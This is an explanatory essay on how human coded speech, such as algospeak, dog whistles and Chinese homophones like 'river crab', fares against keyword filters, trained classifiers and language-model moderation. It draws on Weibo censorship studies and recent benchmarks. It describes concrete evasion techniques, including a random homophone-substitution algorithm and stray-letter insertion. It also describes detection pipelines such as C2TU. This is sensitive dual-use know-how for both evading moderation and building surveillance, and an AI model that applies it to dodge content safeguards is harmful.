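# Can human coded speech stay ahead of language-model surveillance and moderation?

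## What coded speech is and what reads it

"Unalive" is a slang verb meaning to kill or to die. According to Merriam-Webster's *unalive* entry, this use arose on video platforms such as TikTok, where people adopted it to keep the platform from flagging or removing their videos and comments. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) traces the verb to a joke in a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon, in which one character cannot bring himself to say "kill". It reached TikTok in early 2021, and the American Dialect Society chose it as that year's Euphemism of the Year.

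For "unalive" to work, other viewers must understand it and the software that screens posts must not. Those viewers include strangers, because TikTok shows a video to people who have never heard of its maker. Many people also miss the meaning, though nobody was hiding it from them. The blogger Anil Dash (2026) writes in *We are going to kill “unalive”* that the people he asks who were born in the 20th century usually have no idea what it means.

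Coded speech is wording that a writer chooses so that intended readers understand a meaning that censors, moderators or outsiders miss. The practice is far older than the internet. British gay men, for example, once used Polari, a slang that let them talk in public without giving themselves away. For most of the web's history, automated screening relied on lists of forbidden words or on programs trained on examples to recognize bad posts. Now it can use a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text that can interpret and write language. Some operators use these models for moderation, which means removing a text or showing it to fewer people. Others use them for surveillance, which means collecting information about the person who wrote it.

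### Who is shut out, and what a reader needs

Several similar practices differ in whom their wording excludes and what a reader needs to recover the meaning.

An ordinary euphemism such as "passed away" spares feelings, and any fluent speaker understands it. "Unalive" has partly become one. The linguist Adam Aleksic, quoted by Grammarphobia, describes school pupils who hand in essays on Hamlet "unaliving himself". Those essays don't go through a filter, and the pupils use the word because they find it easier to use.

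Algospeak is coded speech that people use on social platforms to avoid automated moderation, real or supposed. It is meant to exclude machines, while a human reader needs little more than fluency and some time online to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) calls this an inversion of classical cryptography, which keeps out human eavesdroppers but leaves the text easy for machines to process. The definition includes supposed moderation because, as Dash points out, users often act on a belief about the filter that none of them wants to test.

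Encryption prevents any human or machine without the key from reading a message. With the key, either can recover the text exactly, without any cultural knowledge. Encrypted messages also are not disguised as innocent ones.

In-group jargon is vocabulary that people understand by belonging to a particular community or following it closely. For example, a teenager might type "9" to warn a friend that a parent is watching. Jargon excludes outsiders, sometimes on purpose and often because members talk mostly to each other.

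A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent public meaning and a second meaning for a chosen audience. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most listeners take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites take to mean "Jewish". Listeners outside the chosen audience don't notice that they have missed anything, because the sentence is complete and harmless without the second meaning. If someone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant only the innocent one.

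These categories overlap. A dog whistle used to get past a filter is also algospeak, and algospeak becomes jargon when it is dense enough. The point at which this happens depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that writer and audience share.

### Changes of form and changes of meaning

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts disguises into eleven classes of mechanism, based on how a reader recovers the meaning rather than why the writer hid it. A coarser division can predict much of what a machine will find hard.

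In a change of form, the writer keeps the word but alters how it looks or sounds. The writer can change the spelling ("w33d" for weed) or the script, as when someone types Arabic in Latin letters and digits. In homophone substitution, the writer replaces a word with one or more words that sound the same or nearly the same, such as "not see" for Nazi. A picture can also stand in for the word, as when an ear of corn means porn because "corn" rhymes with "porn".

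In a change of meaning, the writer leaves ordinary words intact but uses them to mean something else. For example, "accountant" is a code word for a sex worker, and "the bald billionaire" alludes to Jeff Bezos. Irony requires no special vocabulary, as when a user congratulates the authorities on a policy that every reader knows has failed.

A coded word with a changed form contains a clue to its meaning. Someone who has never seen "w33d" can work it out from the letters. "Accountant" has no such clue because it is a correctly spelled dictionary word, so the reader must already know the second sense or infer it from context. Neologisms, meaning newly coined words and old words with new senses, include both kinds. Readers can more or less work out "unalive", for example, from the word itself.

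Fillies and colleagues took twenty false statements about COVID-19, disguised a growing share of the words in each by seven methods, and asked language models to restore the originals. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, restored most respelled and sound-alike words however many the researchers changed. When they introduced a single unfamiliar code word, it succeeded in only about 40% of cases. The test probably overstates how well code words hide meaning, because the researchers made up their own disguises. No community had used them and no web page had explained them, which rarely stays true of a real code word.

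Writers also combine methods. The ear of corn, for example, starts with a rhyme and then replaces the rhyming word with a picture. Firoozfar and colleagues marked 1,737 coded expressions in posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and 257 of them used more than one method.

### Three kinds of reader

The oldest automated reader of coded speech is the keyword filter, software that blocks or flags text containing strings on a list. It only compares characters, so if "kill" is on the list and the writer types "unalive", the post goes through, however obvious the meaning is to a person. The operator can add "unalive" to the list, which works until the next substitute appears. If the substitute is an ordinary word, such as "accountant", blocking it also blocks posts about actual accountants. A filter can also match part of an unrelated word, so one that strips out "ass" will mangle "assistance". Some people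 set up their own filters to keep distressing subjects out of their feeds, and Dash notes that these stop working once everybody misspells the distressing words.

Next came the classifier trained on labelled examples. Its developers collect thousands of posts, have people mark each as acceptable or not, and fit a program to the statistical differences between the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that the classifier never receives the written policy and can only approximate it from the labels. A threat with one altered word may still resemble the threats in the training data, but if the score depended mostly on that word, it drops. Mendelsohn and colleagues showed this with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that scores text for toxicity. When they replaced the usual names of groups in hateful sentences with dog whistles, the scores fell sharply although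 the messages had not changed. Once developers notice such a gap, they can repair it by labelling new examples and retraining.

A language model receives the rule and the post together when it judges the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the platform combines an instruction, the policy and the content into one prompt, gets from the model a probability that the content violates the policy, and acts if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. When a writer alters a word, the model can still use the rest of the post and whatever its training text contained about the altered word, which for "unalive" includes dictionary entries and years of ordinary use. The platform can change what it forbids by editing a paragraph of policy, without retraining the model.

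A language model detected coded wording more accurately than trained classifiers when Firoozfar and colleagues tested several systems on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. Two trained classifiers were right about 68% of the time. The language model GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time with a plain prompt, and 84% with a prompt that described the eleven mechanisms. The researchers kept posts that shared a source keyword together in either the training or the test material, so the classifiers faced terms they had not trained on, as they would with a new code word. But both classifiers were simple models that count words or letter sequences, and a large platform would have something stronger. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

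Operators can use more than one system to read messages. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the material worth examining and sends only that to the slower model. Coded speech that the classifiers miss therefore never reaches the slower model.

### Detecting, decoding, judging

"Reading" coded speech covers three steps: detecting that a text is coded, decoding what it means, and judging whether it breaks a rule.

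Researchers who study dog whistles ask models to detect and decode them in separate questions. For detection, *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) gives a model a post and a definition of a dog whistle, and asks whether the post contains one. For decoding, one prompt in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives a model sentences already known to contain a particular dog whistle, and asks what it covertly means and which group it targets.

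A model can sometimes judge a coded message correctly without decoding it. When Fillies and colleagues replaced words with emoji, all seven of their models still classified most statements as misinformation, even when the disguise was too heavy for them to restore most of the originals. The researchers suggest that models can flag an anomalous pattern without recovering its meaning. A simpler explanation is that the words left in plain English were enough to identify the statements as misinformation.

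Judging can also go wrong even when the decoding is perfect, because the right answer depends on the rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) observes that one community may allow an expression that another forbids. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a test set of 50,000 posts in which changing only the policy changes the correct label for 10,000 of them. Someone who writes that a brother "unalived himself" may be grieving, and telling a moderator only that the post contains algospeak will not help them decide what to do with it.

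Two kinds of error are possible at each step. A false positive is an innocent text that the system flags; a false negative is a target text that it misses. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 posts, 100 of them coded, with these invented results:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded post | 60 | 40 (false negatives) |
| Plain post | 20 (false positives) | 880 |

Suppose a collection contains 100 target texts, and a detector flags 80 texts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are targets, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of target texts that it flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Lowering the threshold for a flag generally raises recall and lowers precision.

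Precision also depends on how rare the target is, so published figures are easy to misread. In the test by Firoozfar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached 86% precision and 77% recall on coded posts when its prompt included the eleven mechanisms. But 45% of the test posts were coded, because the researchers had searched for posts likely to be coded. The model also flagged 10% of the plain posts. At the same error rates, if 100 of 10,000 posts were coded, the model would flag 77 coded posts and 990 plain ones, and precision would fall to about 7%.

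Language models have a further limit, the training cutoff, which is the date after which no new text enters their training data. The training data of a model with a 2020 cutoff could include "unalive" as a rare old adjective and as a cartoon joke, but not as TikTok slang. An operator can make up for some of this by adding newer examples or a glossary to the prompt, but only if somebody has already found the new term.

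### What staying ahead could mean

In the plainest sense, coded speech stays ahead when a post survives, meaning the platform leaves it up and does not cut its reach. Anyone can check whether a post is still there, but its survival doesn't prove that the software missed the meaning. The software may have decoded the post and classified it as harmless, or no rule may have forbidden the plain word. The abundance of "unalive" on social media is consistent with all three explanations.

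In another sense, a term stays ahead if it goes unread for as long as its purpose requires. A code word for the place of a protest has to last a few days, while a persecuted group's word for itself has to last for years. In the 1988 American presidential election, an outside group that supported George Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on furlough from prison. Critics soon called it racist, and Mendelsohn and colleagues describe how the name then stopped working as a dog whistle, though Bush had already won by that time.

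Coded speech could also stay ahead if decoding it cost the censor too much. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a large model such as GPT-4o at cents per decision, for platforms that make billions of decisions a day. At one cent each, a billion decisions cost $10 million. According to the paper, a model slower than 100 milliseconds also cannot screen posts before publication. The paper presents a much smaller model that runs on one consumer graphics card and equals or beats the large ones in its tests on seven kinds of harm. It replies in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, which may still be too slow to screen posts before publication, but screening is clearly getting cheaper and faster. Cost also protects individuals less than it protects a crowd. If a censor cares about only a thousand people, and each writes ten posts a day, reading all their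 posts at a cent each costs $100 a day.

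## Homophones against keyword censorship in China

Mandarin has far more characters than syllables. It has about 418 basic syllables, or 1,298 counting the four tones, according to *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*. About 3,500 characters are in common use, so on average about eight of them share each basic syllable. *Masked Syllable Priming Effects in Word and Picture Naming in Chinese* notes that languages such as Dutch have more than 12,000 syllables. Chinese speakers who want to disguise a word can usually choose from several homophones, while English speakers have to rely on a lucky coincidence such as "not see" for "Nazi".

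*Internet use predicts Chinese character spelling performance of junior high school students* describes the pinyin method, in which a user types the sound of a word in Latin letters and then selects the right characters from among homophones. A careless selection produces the wrong homophone by accident, so a deliberate one can pass for a typing error.

Readers can recover the missing word from its sound and the rest of the sentence. In *Contextual Support for Less Salient Homophones and Pun Humor Appreciation*, Zheng and Wang (2022) tracked the eyes of 68 students as they read puns. In one, a men's hospital promises to solve your 男题 ("male problems"), which sounds like 难题 ("difficulties"). The students' eye movements suggested that an unwritten word is easier to recover when it is more familiar than the written one, as a censored word often is. But sound helps readers less than shape does.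 In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put wrong characters into sentences without warning readers. Homophones slowed the readers more than look-alikes did, though the readers still answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly.

### River crab

In 2004 the Chinese Communist Party announced the goal of a "harmonious society", and the government later used harmony to justify censoring the internet. Users began to say sarcastically that a deleted post had been "harmonized". When censors started blocking that word too, users replaced 和谐 (héxié, "harmony") with 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab"). The two words sound the same except for the tone of the second syllable, but they share no characters, so a keyword filter for one won't match the other.

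The substitute also worked as a joke. *River crab*, an entry in China Digital Times' lexicon of Chinese internet slang, explains that "crab" was already slang for a bully and that a deleted post is said to have been "river-crabbed." WVTF's *Don't get river crabbed* (2024), a radio commentary on an official campaign against wordplay, still used the term as a stock example.

However, a homophone is less useful for evading censorship once it becomes famous. The "grass-mud horse", the river crab's enemy in internet folklore, has a name that sounds like an obscene insult. According to China Digital Times' *Decoding the Chinese Internet* (2015), the term got past the censors until it became known all over the country.

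### What the censors did on Weibo

Most of the research on this contest between users and censors concerns Sina Weibo, a microblogging site similar to Twitter, whose users sent about 100 million messages a day in 2012. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes how Chinese sites censored their users. Software blocked posts that contained banned words, but users had little trouble evading it. Employees then read the published posts and deleted those they objected to. According to the paper, this second kind of censorship "cannot be evaded by clever phrasing".

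Weibo also censored posts quickly. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) followed about 3,500 users whose posts Weibo often deleted, checking each account once a minute. Deletions were most frequent five to ten minutes after a post appeared. Almost 30% came within half an hour and more than 90% within a day.

Weibo deleted some posts long after they appeared. One disguised phrase in Zhu and colleagues' data was "Celestial Empire" with its first character replaced by a look-alike. For more than three weeks, Weibo deleted no more than six posts a day containing it. Then, on 22 August 2012, it deleted 14 within several minutes, some of them weeks old. Zhu and colleagues think a censor had probably discovered the phrase and ordered its removal everywhere. Posts that get past the filter with a coded word therefore remain at risk, because once a censor understands the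 word, one search can find every post that used it.

The filter was also stricter with some users than with others, so a disguise that worked for a newcomer could fail for a known critic. In *Whiskey, Weed, and Wukan on the World Wide Web*, Aase, Crandall and colleagues (2012) found that they could post a banned name on Weibo by inserting stray letters between its characters. After they posted the plain name and triggered the filter, Weibo caught the version with stray letters too. They tested this informally, and they think Weibo saves resources by looking for near matches only in posts from users who have already triggered the filter.

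Aase and colleagues also tracked mentions of Wukan, a village in southern China where protests began on 12 December 2011 after a man died in police custody. Posts naming the village peaked that day. On 13 December people started writing "Niaokan", which looks almost the same in Chinese, and by 14 December, with thousands of police around the village, the real name had nearly vanished from Weibo. It came back on 21 December, when the government and the villagers announced a peaceful agreement. Until then, the substitute name gave people a way to mention Wukan, but the censors still kept the village from becoming a trending topic.

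### How users adapted

Weibo users often coined substitutes for sensitive words before censors started deleting posts. *Tweeting Under Pressure* (Chen, Zhang and Wilson, 2013) studied posts and comments collected from 280,250 politically active users over 44 days. Users had invented new substitutes in 11 of the 37 trending topics it identified. In the two most heavily censored topics, substitutes appeared in 63% to 97% of posts and comments, depending on the group of users. They were rare even in moderately censored topics.

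One of the two topics was a story about a taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping. At first people used the driver's name and its substitute about equally. Ten hours after Weibo began deleting posts with the name, use of the substitute rose sharply and use of the name declined. Few users switched, since only about 9% in any group of topics used both forms. The change came from people who joined the conversation later and mostly chose the substitute.

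Few of these substitutes were homophones. An official whom users mocked for his expensive watch became "brother no-watch", and the taxi driver became "Beijing taxi driver", a plain description. The need to evade censorship also can't explain all of the substitutions. Chen and colleagues found no case of Weibo censoring a comment, yet in the heavily censored topics, 44% of comments under posts with the original word used a substitute. The commenters may not have known that comments were safe, or may just have liked the nickname.

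For *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 526 people, nearly all of them Weibo users. Respondents rated satire, acronyms and homophones as the most effective ways around censorship. Most respondents were young women, and about two thirds were students. The researchers used their own Weibo accounts to recruit some of them, and Weibo then suspended two of those accounts.

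The survey measured what users believe works, and they have poor evidence for judging that. When Zhu, Phipps and colleagues tested Weibo with banned words, the site sometimes showed them a post as published while hiding it from everyone else. A user who saw this would conclude that the disguise had worked. Satire's high rating is still plausible, because a satirical post need not contain any word that a keyword filter could match.

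### Choosing a different homophone every time

Censors eventually add widely used homophones to their keyword lists. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes a program meant to avoid this by choosing a homophone at random each time it replaces a keyword.

The program starts from a censored word, such as 政府 (zhèngfǔ, "government"). For each character, it lists all the characters with the same syllable, ignoring tone, and combines these into candidate substitutes. A candidate made of characters c₁ to cₙ scores p(c₁) + … + p(cₙ), where p(c) is the percentile rank of character c by frequency among characters with the same sound. The program then picks one of the twenty highest-scoring candidates at random.

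The preference for common characters helps readers, who know them, and hinders censors, because the same characters appear in innocent posts. Many of the substitutes mean nothing as words, but their characters can still end up next to each other by accident because written Chinese has no spaces between words. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (Zhu, Bronk and Wallach, 2011) points out that the full name of China's foreign ministry happens to contain the characters for "overseas". Such accidents are much rarer with long strings, so a censor could ban those and block almost no innocent posts. The program therefore shortens words of four or five characters to two or three.

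To find out whether altered posts survived longer, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues took 608 posts that Weibo had once censored. They posted each one in its original wording and in an altered version, using twelve new accounts, and checked every minute for 48 hours. Their counts work out as follows:

| | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Posted or attempted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
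| Deleted individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
| Lost when Weibo disabled the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Among the posts that Weibo deleted individually, the 31 in the original wording lasted 1.3 hours on average and the 177 in the altered wording lasted 3.94 hours, about three times as long. This comparison excludes the 195 originals that disappeared with their accounts, as well as every post that survived. After two days, 54% of the originals and 55% of the altered posts were still visible, a difference that could easily be chance. The homophones delayed deletion by two or three hours for some posts that Weibo deleted anyway, which might be enough for a call to gather the same afternoon.

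More than half of the originals also survived, although Weibo had censored the same text before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest this was because the new accounts had no followers and many of the posts were about events long past. Their results may not apply to well-known writers discussing the day's news, because the censors would watch them more closely.

Twenty-two Chinese speakers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part in the comprehension experiment. Three of them read each altered post. The readers reported difficulty in 52 of 1,824 readings. At least two of the three readers reported no difficulty with 605 of the 608 posts, which is the basis for the claim that people understood 99% of the posts.

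Recovering the hidden words was harder. Readers guessed all the original keywords in 30% of readings and at least half in 60%, even though the scoring accepted partial matches. Most readers apparently got the gist, or thought they did, without decoding every word. The instructions told them that the posts contained homophones, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have noticed unprompted. In other ways the test was harder than real life, because the readers didn't know the writers and saw old posts out of context. Two of the three posts that confused most readers were about news from almost two years earlier.

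### What it would cost to fight back

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated what Weibo would have to spend to defeat the method. The simplest response would be to ban all the substitutes. The researchers had a list of 422 censored keywords, for which the program generated 8,400 different homophones. They searched for these in 11.7 million uncensored posts and found an average of 5,510 matches per keyword. They scaled this up to Weibo's 100 million posts a day:

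5,510 ÷ 11.7 million × 100 million ≈ 47,000 innocent posts per keyword per day

47,000 × 422 keywords ≈ 20 million innocent posts per day

A ban would therefore remove about a fifth of what people wrote on Weibo. Zhu, Bronk and Wallach found that Chinese search engines did block some harmless terms because those terms shared characters with pornographic ones. But Weibo exists to carry ordinary conversation, so it could hardly delete that much of it.

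The alternative was to have people read the matches. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues assumed, following Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, that an efficient censor reads 50 posts a minute. At that speed, reading the 47,000 posts matched per keyword each day takes 940 minutes, or more than 15 hours. Covering all 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, or roughly 830 people working eight-hour shifts.

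These figures are rough. The total of 20 million counts a post twice if it matches substitutes for two different keywords. But the researchers averaged over the twenty substitutes for each keyword, so banning all twenty would hit more than 47,000 posts. A real list could also be much longer than 422 keywords. The Open Technology Fund reports that the research group Citizen Lab found 19,464 keywords on three Chinese live-streaming apps in 2015 and 2016.

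The need for 830 extra readers probably would not have deterred anyone, since King and colleagues write that individual Chinese sites already employed up to 1,000 censors each. Weibo also did not have to read every match. It could search for homophones only in the posts of users who had already triggered the filter, as it seems to have done with stray letters. It could also delete many posts after reading one. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues found that when Weibo deleted a post, most of its reposts usually disappeared within minutes.

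The cost argument also assumes that the censor cannot read context cheaply. Suppose 100 coded posts are hidden among 47,000 innocent ones. A keyword filter that flags them all has a precision of about 0.2%. A person can tell them apart by reading the sentences, but must be paid to do so. Software that could do the same would remove most of the false positives that the cost argument depends on.

Choosing substitutes at random defeats a keyword list but offers little protection against such software, which works from the sound and the surrounding sentence and doesn't need to have seen the substitute before. Many of the program's substitutes would also be conspicuous because they aren't words. In the eye-tracking experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students stumbled over errors of this kind without being warned about them.

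The Weibo experiments from 2011 to 2015 are evidence about keyword filters backed by human readers. When Weibo announced a campaign against homophones in July 2022, it still promised to refine its "keyword identification model", according to the South China Morning Post's *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, 'misspelt' words*. Using a language model does not necessarily make reading posts cheaper. A censor who reads 50 posts a minute reads 3,000 an hour. At one cent per decision, a large model would cost $30 for the same work, which may be more than the censor earns. Smaller, cheaper models would save money if they could read disguised Chinese well enough.

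## How language models read disguised Chinese

Unlike a keyword filter, a language model can use the sound of the characters and the rest of the sentence. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 4,582 Chinese posts, half of them offensive, after replacing about 30% of the characters in each with homophones. GPT-4o judged whether each post was offensive, and a keyword filter checked the same posts against a list of swear words.

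They measured the results by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the plain posts and 0.73 on the disguised ones. The keyword list's score fell from 0.30 to 0.003. The list did badly even on plain posts because the researchers had favored inoffensive posts that contained swear words. The two sets of scores may not be on the same scale, because GPT-4o's is an average over offensive and inoffensive posts, and a list that flagged nothing would still get about 0.33 on that average. But the homophones clearly disabled the list, and they lowered GPT-4o's score by less than a tenth.

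A program had chosen these homophones from a dictionary, however, and people are more inventive.

### Sound

Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, tested whether models can work from sound alone. They took common four-character idioms, replaced characters with homophones until the result was nonsense, and asked for the original. Three Chinese students got nearly all of them right. GPT-4o got 62%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), got 98%.

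GPT-4o had the knowledge to decode the nonsense strings. When the researchers split the task in two, it gave the right pronunciation for 99.6% of the strings and found the right idiom from the pronunciation 94.6% of the time. Doing the two steps in sequence would therefore work about 94% of the time. Reasoning models do roughly that by writing out the pinyin and working from it.

In another task, the models had to find the pun in a sentence and recover the word hidden behind it. GPT-4o found the pun 98% of the time but recovered the hidden word only 71% of the time.

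A model that has memorized familiar wordplay can look better at decoding than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tested models on xiehouyu, traditional riddle-like sayings that often depend on a pun. The leading Chinese models relied on memorized sayings far more than English-centric models did, and their answers became more than twice as long when the riddles were new.

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 500 real comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote. Every comment contains a sound substitution, but only half are offensive. The rest are jokes and typing errors, so a model can't do well by flagging every homophone. One harmless substitution is "I'm not Miss Li", which in Chinese sounds like "I don't understand".

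| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 44% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 94% | 37% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, given the pinyin as well | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 59% | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 81% | 57% | 0.67 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 88% | 54% | 0.67 |

The models rarely flagged innocent comments, but they missed between 41% and 63% of the offensive ones. They had the most trouble when one Chinese character replaced another. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.57 on those comments and 0.89 on comments that used Latin letters, often in well-known abbreviations.

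One comment literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud, it sounds like a crude way of saying that an idiot has gone crazy. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it reasoned only about the literal meaning, concluded that a remark about a building insults nobody, and said it had found no homophones. Supplying the pinyin worked better because it showed the model how the text sounds. In Xiao and colleagues' results too, GPT-4o's score on homophones rose slightly when it received pinyin along with the text, from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions, although they had concluded that pinyin doesn't help.

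Guo and colleagues had no plain versions of the comments for comparison, so nobody can tell how many misses the disguise caused. The models might have missed some of the insults in plain Chinese too.

### Unmasking homophones step by step

A general-purpose model has to generate the right sound-alike by itself. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes C2TU, a program that first looks up the possible sound-alikes and uses a language model only to choose among them.

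The program starts from a homophone graph, a network that links each Chinese character to every character with the same syllable, whatever the tone. The graph also links characters whose sounds merge in some regional accents, such as "n" and "l", or "sh" and "s". The program then compares every stretch of the post with a list of known toxic words in their plain spelling. A stretch counts as a candidate if it has as many characters as a listed word and each character is linked to the corresponding one. For example, 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") matches 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), its usual meaning online. But 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") also matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll"), even though people who write it usually mean it literally.

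The second stage removes such false matches. Let X be the post as written, and X′ the same post with the toxic word put in place of the candidate. A language model calculates how probable each version is as a piece of Chinese, and the program takes the difference:

d = log P(X) − log P(X′)

If d is negative, the toxic version of the sentence is more probable, so the program makes the replacement. "The kitchen is clean" is far more probable than "the kitchen is troll", so the program keeps "clean". When several candidates have a negative d, the program replaces the one with the lowest d first and then recalculates the others, because each restored word makes the context clearer.

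On the disguised posts from Xiao and colleagues, matching alone restored 78% of the disguised characters, but only about 10% of its changes were correct. Adding the second stage lowered the share restored to 64% but raised the share of correct changes to 90%. The argument that homophones are too expensive to censor assumed that a censor could not afford this kind of sorting, but a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, did it on one graphics card.

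The homophone graph already links every character that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' random method could choose. Their shortened words would escape matching only until someone added the short forms to the list.

C2TU restored whole sentences much better than GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.16, but it had an advantage in the test. According to Ma and colleagues, the disguised words came from a published list of toxic terms. C2TU used a cleaned version of that list, while GPT-4o had no list.

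The program can't find a word that is missing from its list. Ma and colleagues expect the list to go out of date sooner than the graph, because the pronunciation of Chinese characters is fairly stable. They promise never to authorize use of the program by government agencies or companies close to those agencies. But they have published the method and the code, and a government censor already has word lists.

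### Shape

Writers can also disguise a character by changing how it looks. The character 加 (jiā, "add") can be split into 力口, two ordinary characters side by side, or imitated with カロ, two Japanese letters of almost the same shape. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 980 texts in these two ways for *SinoGlyphBench*. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label the original and altered versions of each text as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too unclear to tell.

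Across 176,916 pairs of an original and an altered text, the disguise raised the rate of false negatives by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of false positives by 4.7. The models kept 75.7% of the decisions that they had got right on the original. The scores that Wang and colleagues give for each label imply the following results for every 100 pairs:

| | Altered text labelled correctly | Altered text labelled wrongly |
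|---|---|---|
| Original labelled correctly | 38 | 12 |
| Original labelled wrongly | 7 | 43 |

Disguising the texts therefore left most correct decisions unchanged, but the models were right only about half the time before the disguise and 45% of the time after it. People also found the texts hard to label. Two annotators working independently often disagreed, and the researchers had to reconcile their answers.

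People could still read the altered characters. Two annotators saw 572 of them, one at a time and without context, and correctly identified the original in 99% of their answers. They didn't label whole disguised posts, so there is no human score to compare with the models' decisions.

The models depended heavily on context. They lost 23% of their correct decisions when the researchers altered only the words that decided the label, and 18% when the researchers altered only the other words and left the insult undisguised. Altering both raised the loss to 32%.

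Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that the text might be deliberately disguised. They measured the effect on a smaller set of 157 texts:

| Correct decisions kept, on average | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Split characters, as text | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Foreign look-alikes, as text | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Split characters, as a picture | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Foreign look-alikes, as a picture | 80.7% | 81.7% |

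The warning helped some models much more than others. When foreign look-alikes appeared throughout the text, GPT-5.5 kept 67% of its correct decisions without the warning and 77% with it. Showing models the text as a picture helped with foreign look-alikes, probably because the wrong characters still look nearly right, but it made split characters harder to read. The comparison between pictures and text is rough because only ten of the 12 models could take pictures.

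To locate the errors, the researchers had each model copy the text as it appeared, write down the intended message, and then give its judgment. The first step to fail was reading in 25% of cases, recovering the message in 12%, and judgment in 33%. All three steps succeeded in the other 30%. These shares change by up to nine percentage points depending on how closely the copy has to match the text. The disguise can't explain all the errors of judgment, since the models also mislabelled half of the originals. The models labelled 45% of cases correctly, so in about 15% they must have given the right label despite misreading the text or failing to recover the message.

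The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Disguise by shape hardly worked against the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When the researchers split characters throughout the text without a warning, it kept 98% of its correct decisions, while Intern-S1-Pro kept 52%. With foreign look-alikes, the figures were 92% and 43%.

### Meaning

Understanding a disguised text can take more than reversing one substitution. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Google Maps reviews that Chinese-speaking customers wrote about American businesses. Some customers hide a complaint in wording that the owner and the translation software will misread. In the title's example, a review contains the English words "Newspaper eat". The reader has to translate them into Chinese as 报吃 (bào chī) and say that aloud, which sounds like a hurried 不好吃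 (bù hǎo chī), "not tasty".

The researchers marked the coded wording in 900 reviews and sorted it into seven classes:

- real words that sound like the intended ones, such as "fried chicken" for "super"
- sound-alikes that don't form a real word
- letters or phonetic symbols that stand for a sound
- emoji with a hidden meaning
- characters or symbols that look like the intended ones
- sounds carried over from another language, as in "Newspaper eat"
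- whole sentences of apparent nonsense

They then asked models which reviews in their collection were coded. Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, with a precision of 67%. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79%, with a precision of 77%. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where coded reviews are rarer. The collection has 900 coded reviews out of 7,744, but when the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews that they had not searched for codes, they found only 19 coded ones.

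Many of the "coded" reviews also hide very little. The most common substitution, which appears 102 times, replaces 的, a grammatical word roughly like "of", with 滴 ("drip"). People use it to sound cute, so detecting it shows only that a model can recognize playful spelling.

To test whether the models understood coded reviews, Wan and colleagues had them predict each review's star rating from its text. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual number of stars. GPT-5-mini's error on coded reviews was 0.68. Replacing the codes with their plain meaning lowered it to 0.55, close to the 0.52 for ordinary reviews. Blanking out the coded words instead gave an error of 0.65 or 0.71, depending on the method. GPT-5-mini apparently got little from the coded words and worked out the rating mostly from the rest of the review. Decoding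 made almost no difference for Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2, perhaps because they already understood the codes or because the codes mattered little to the rating.

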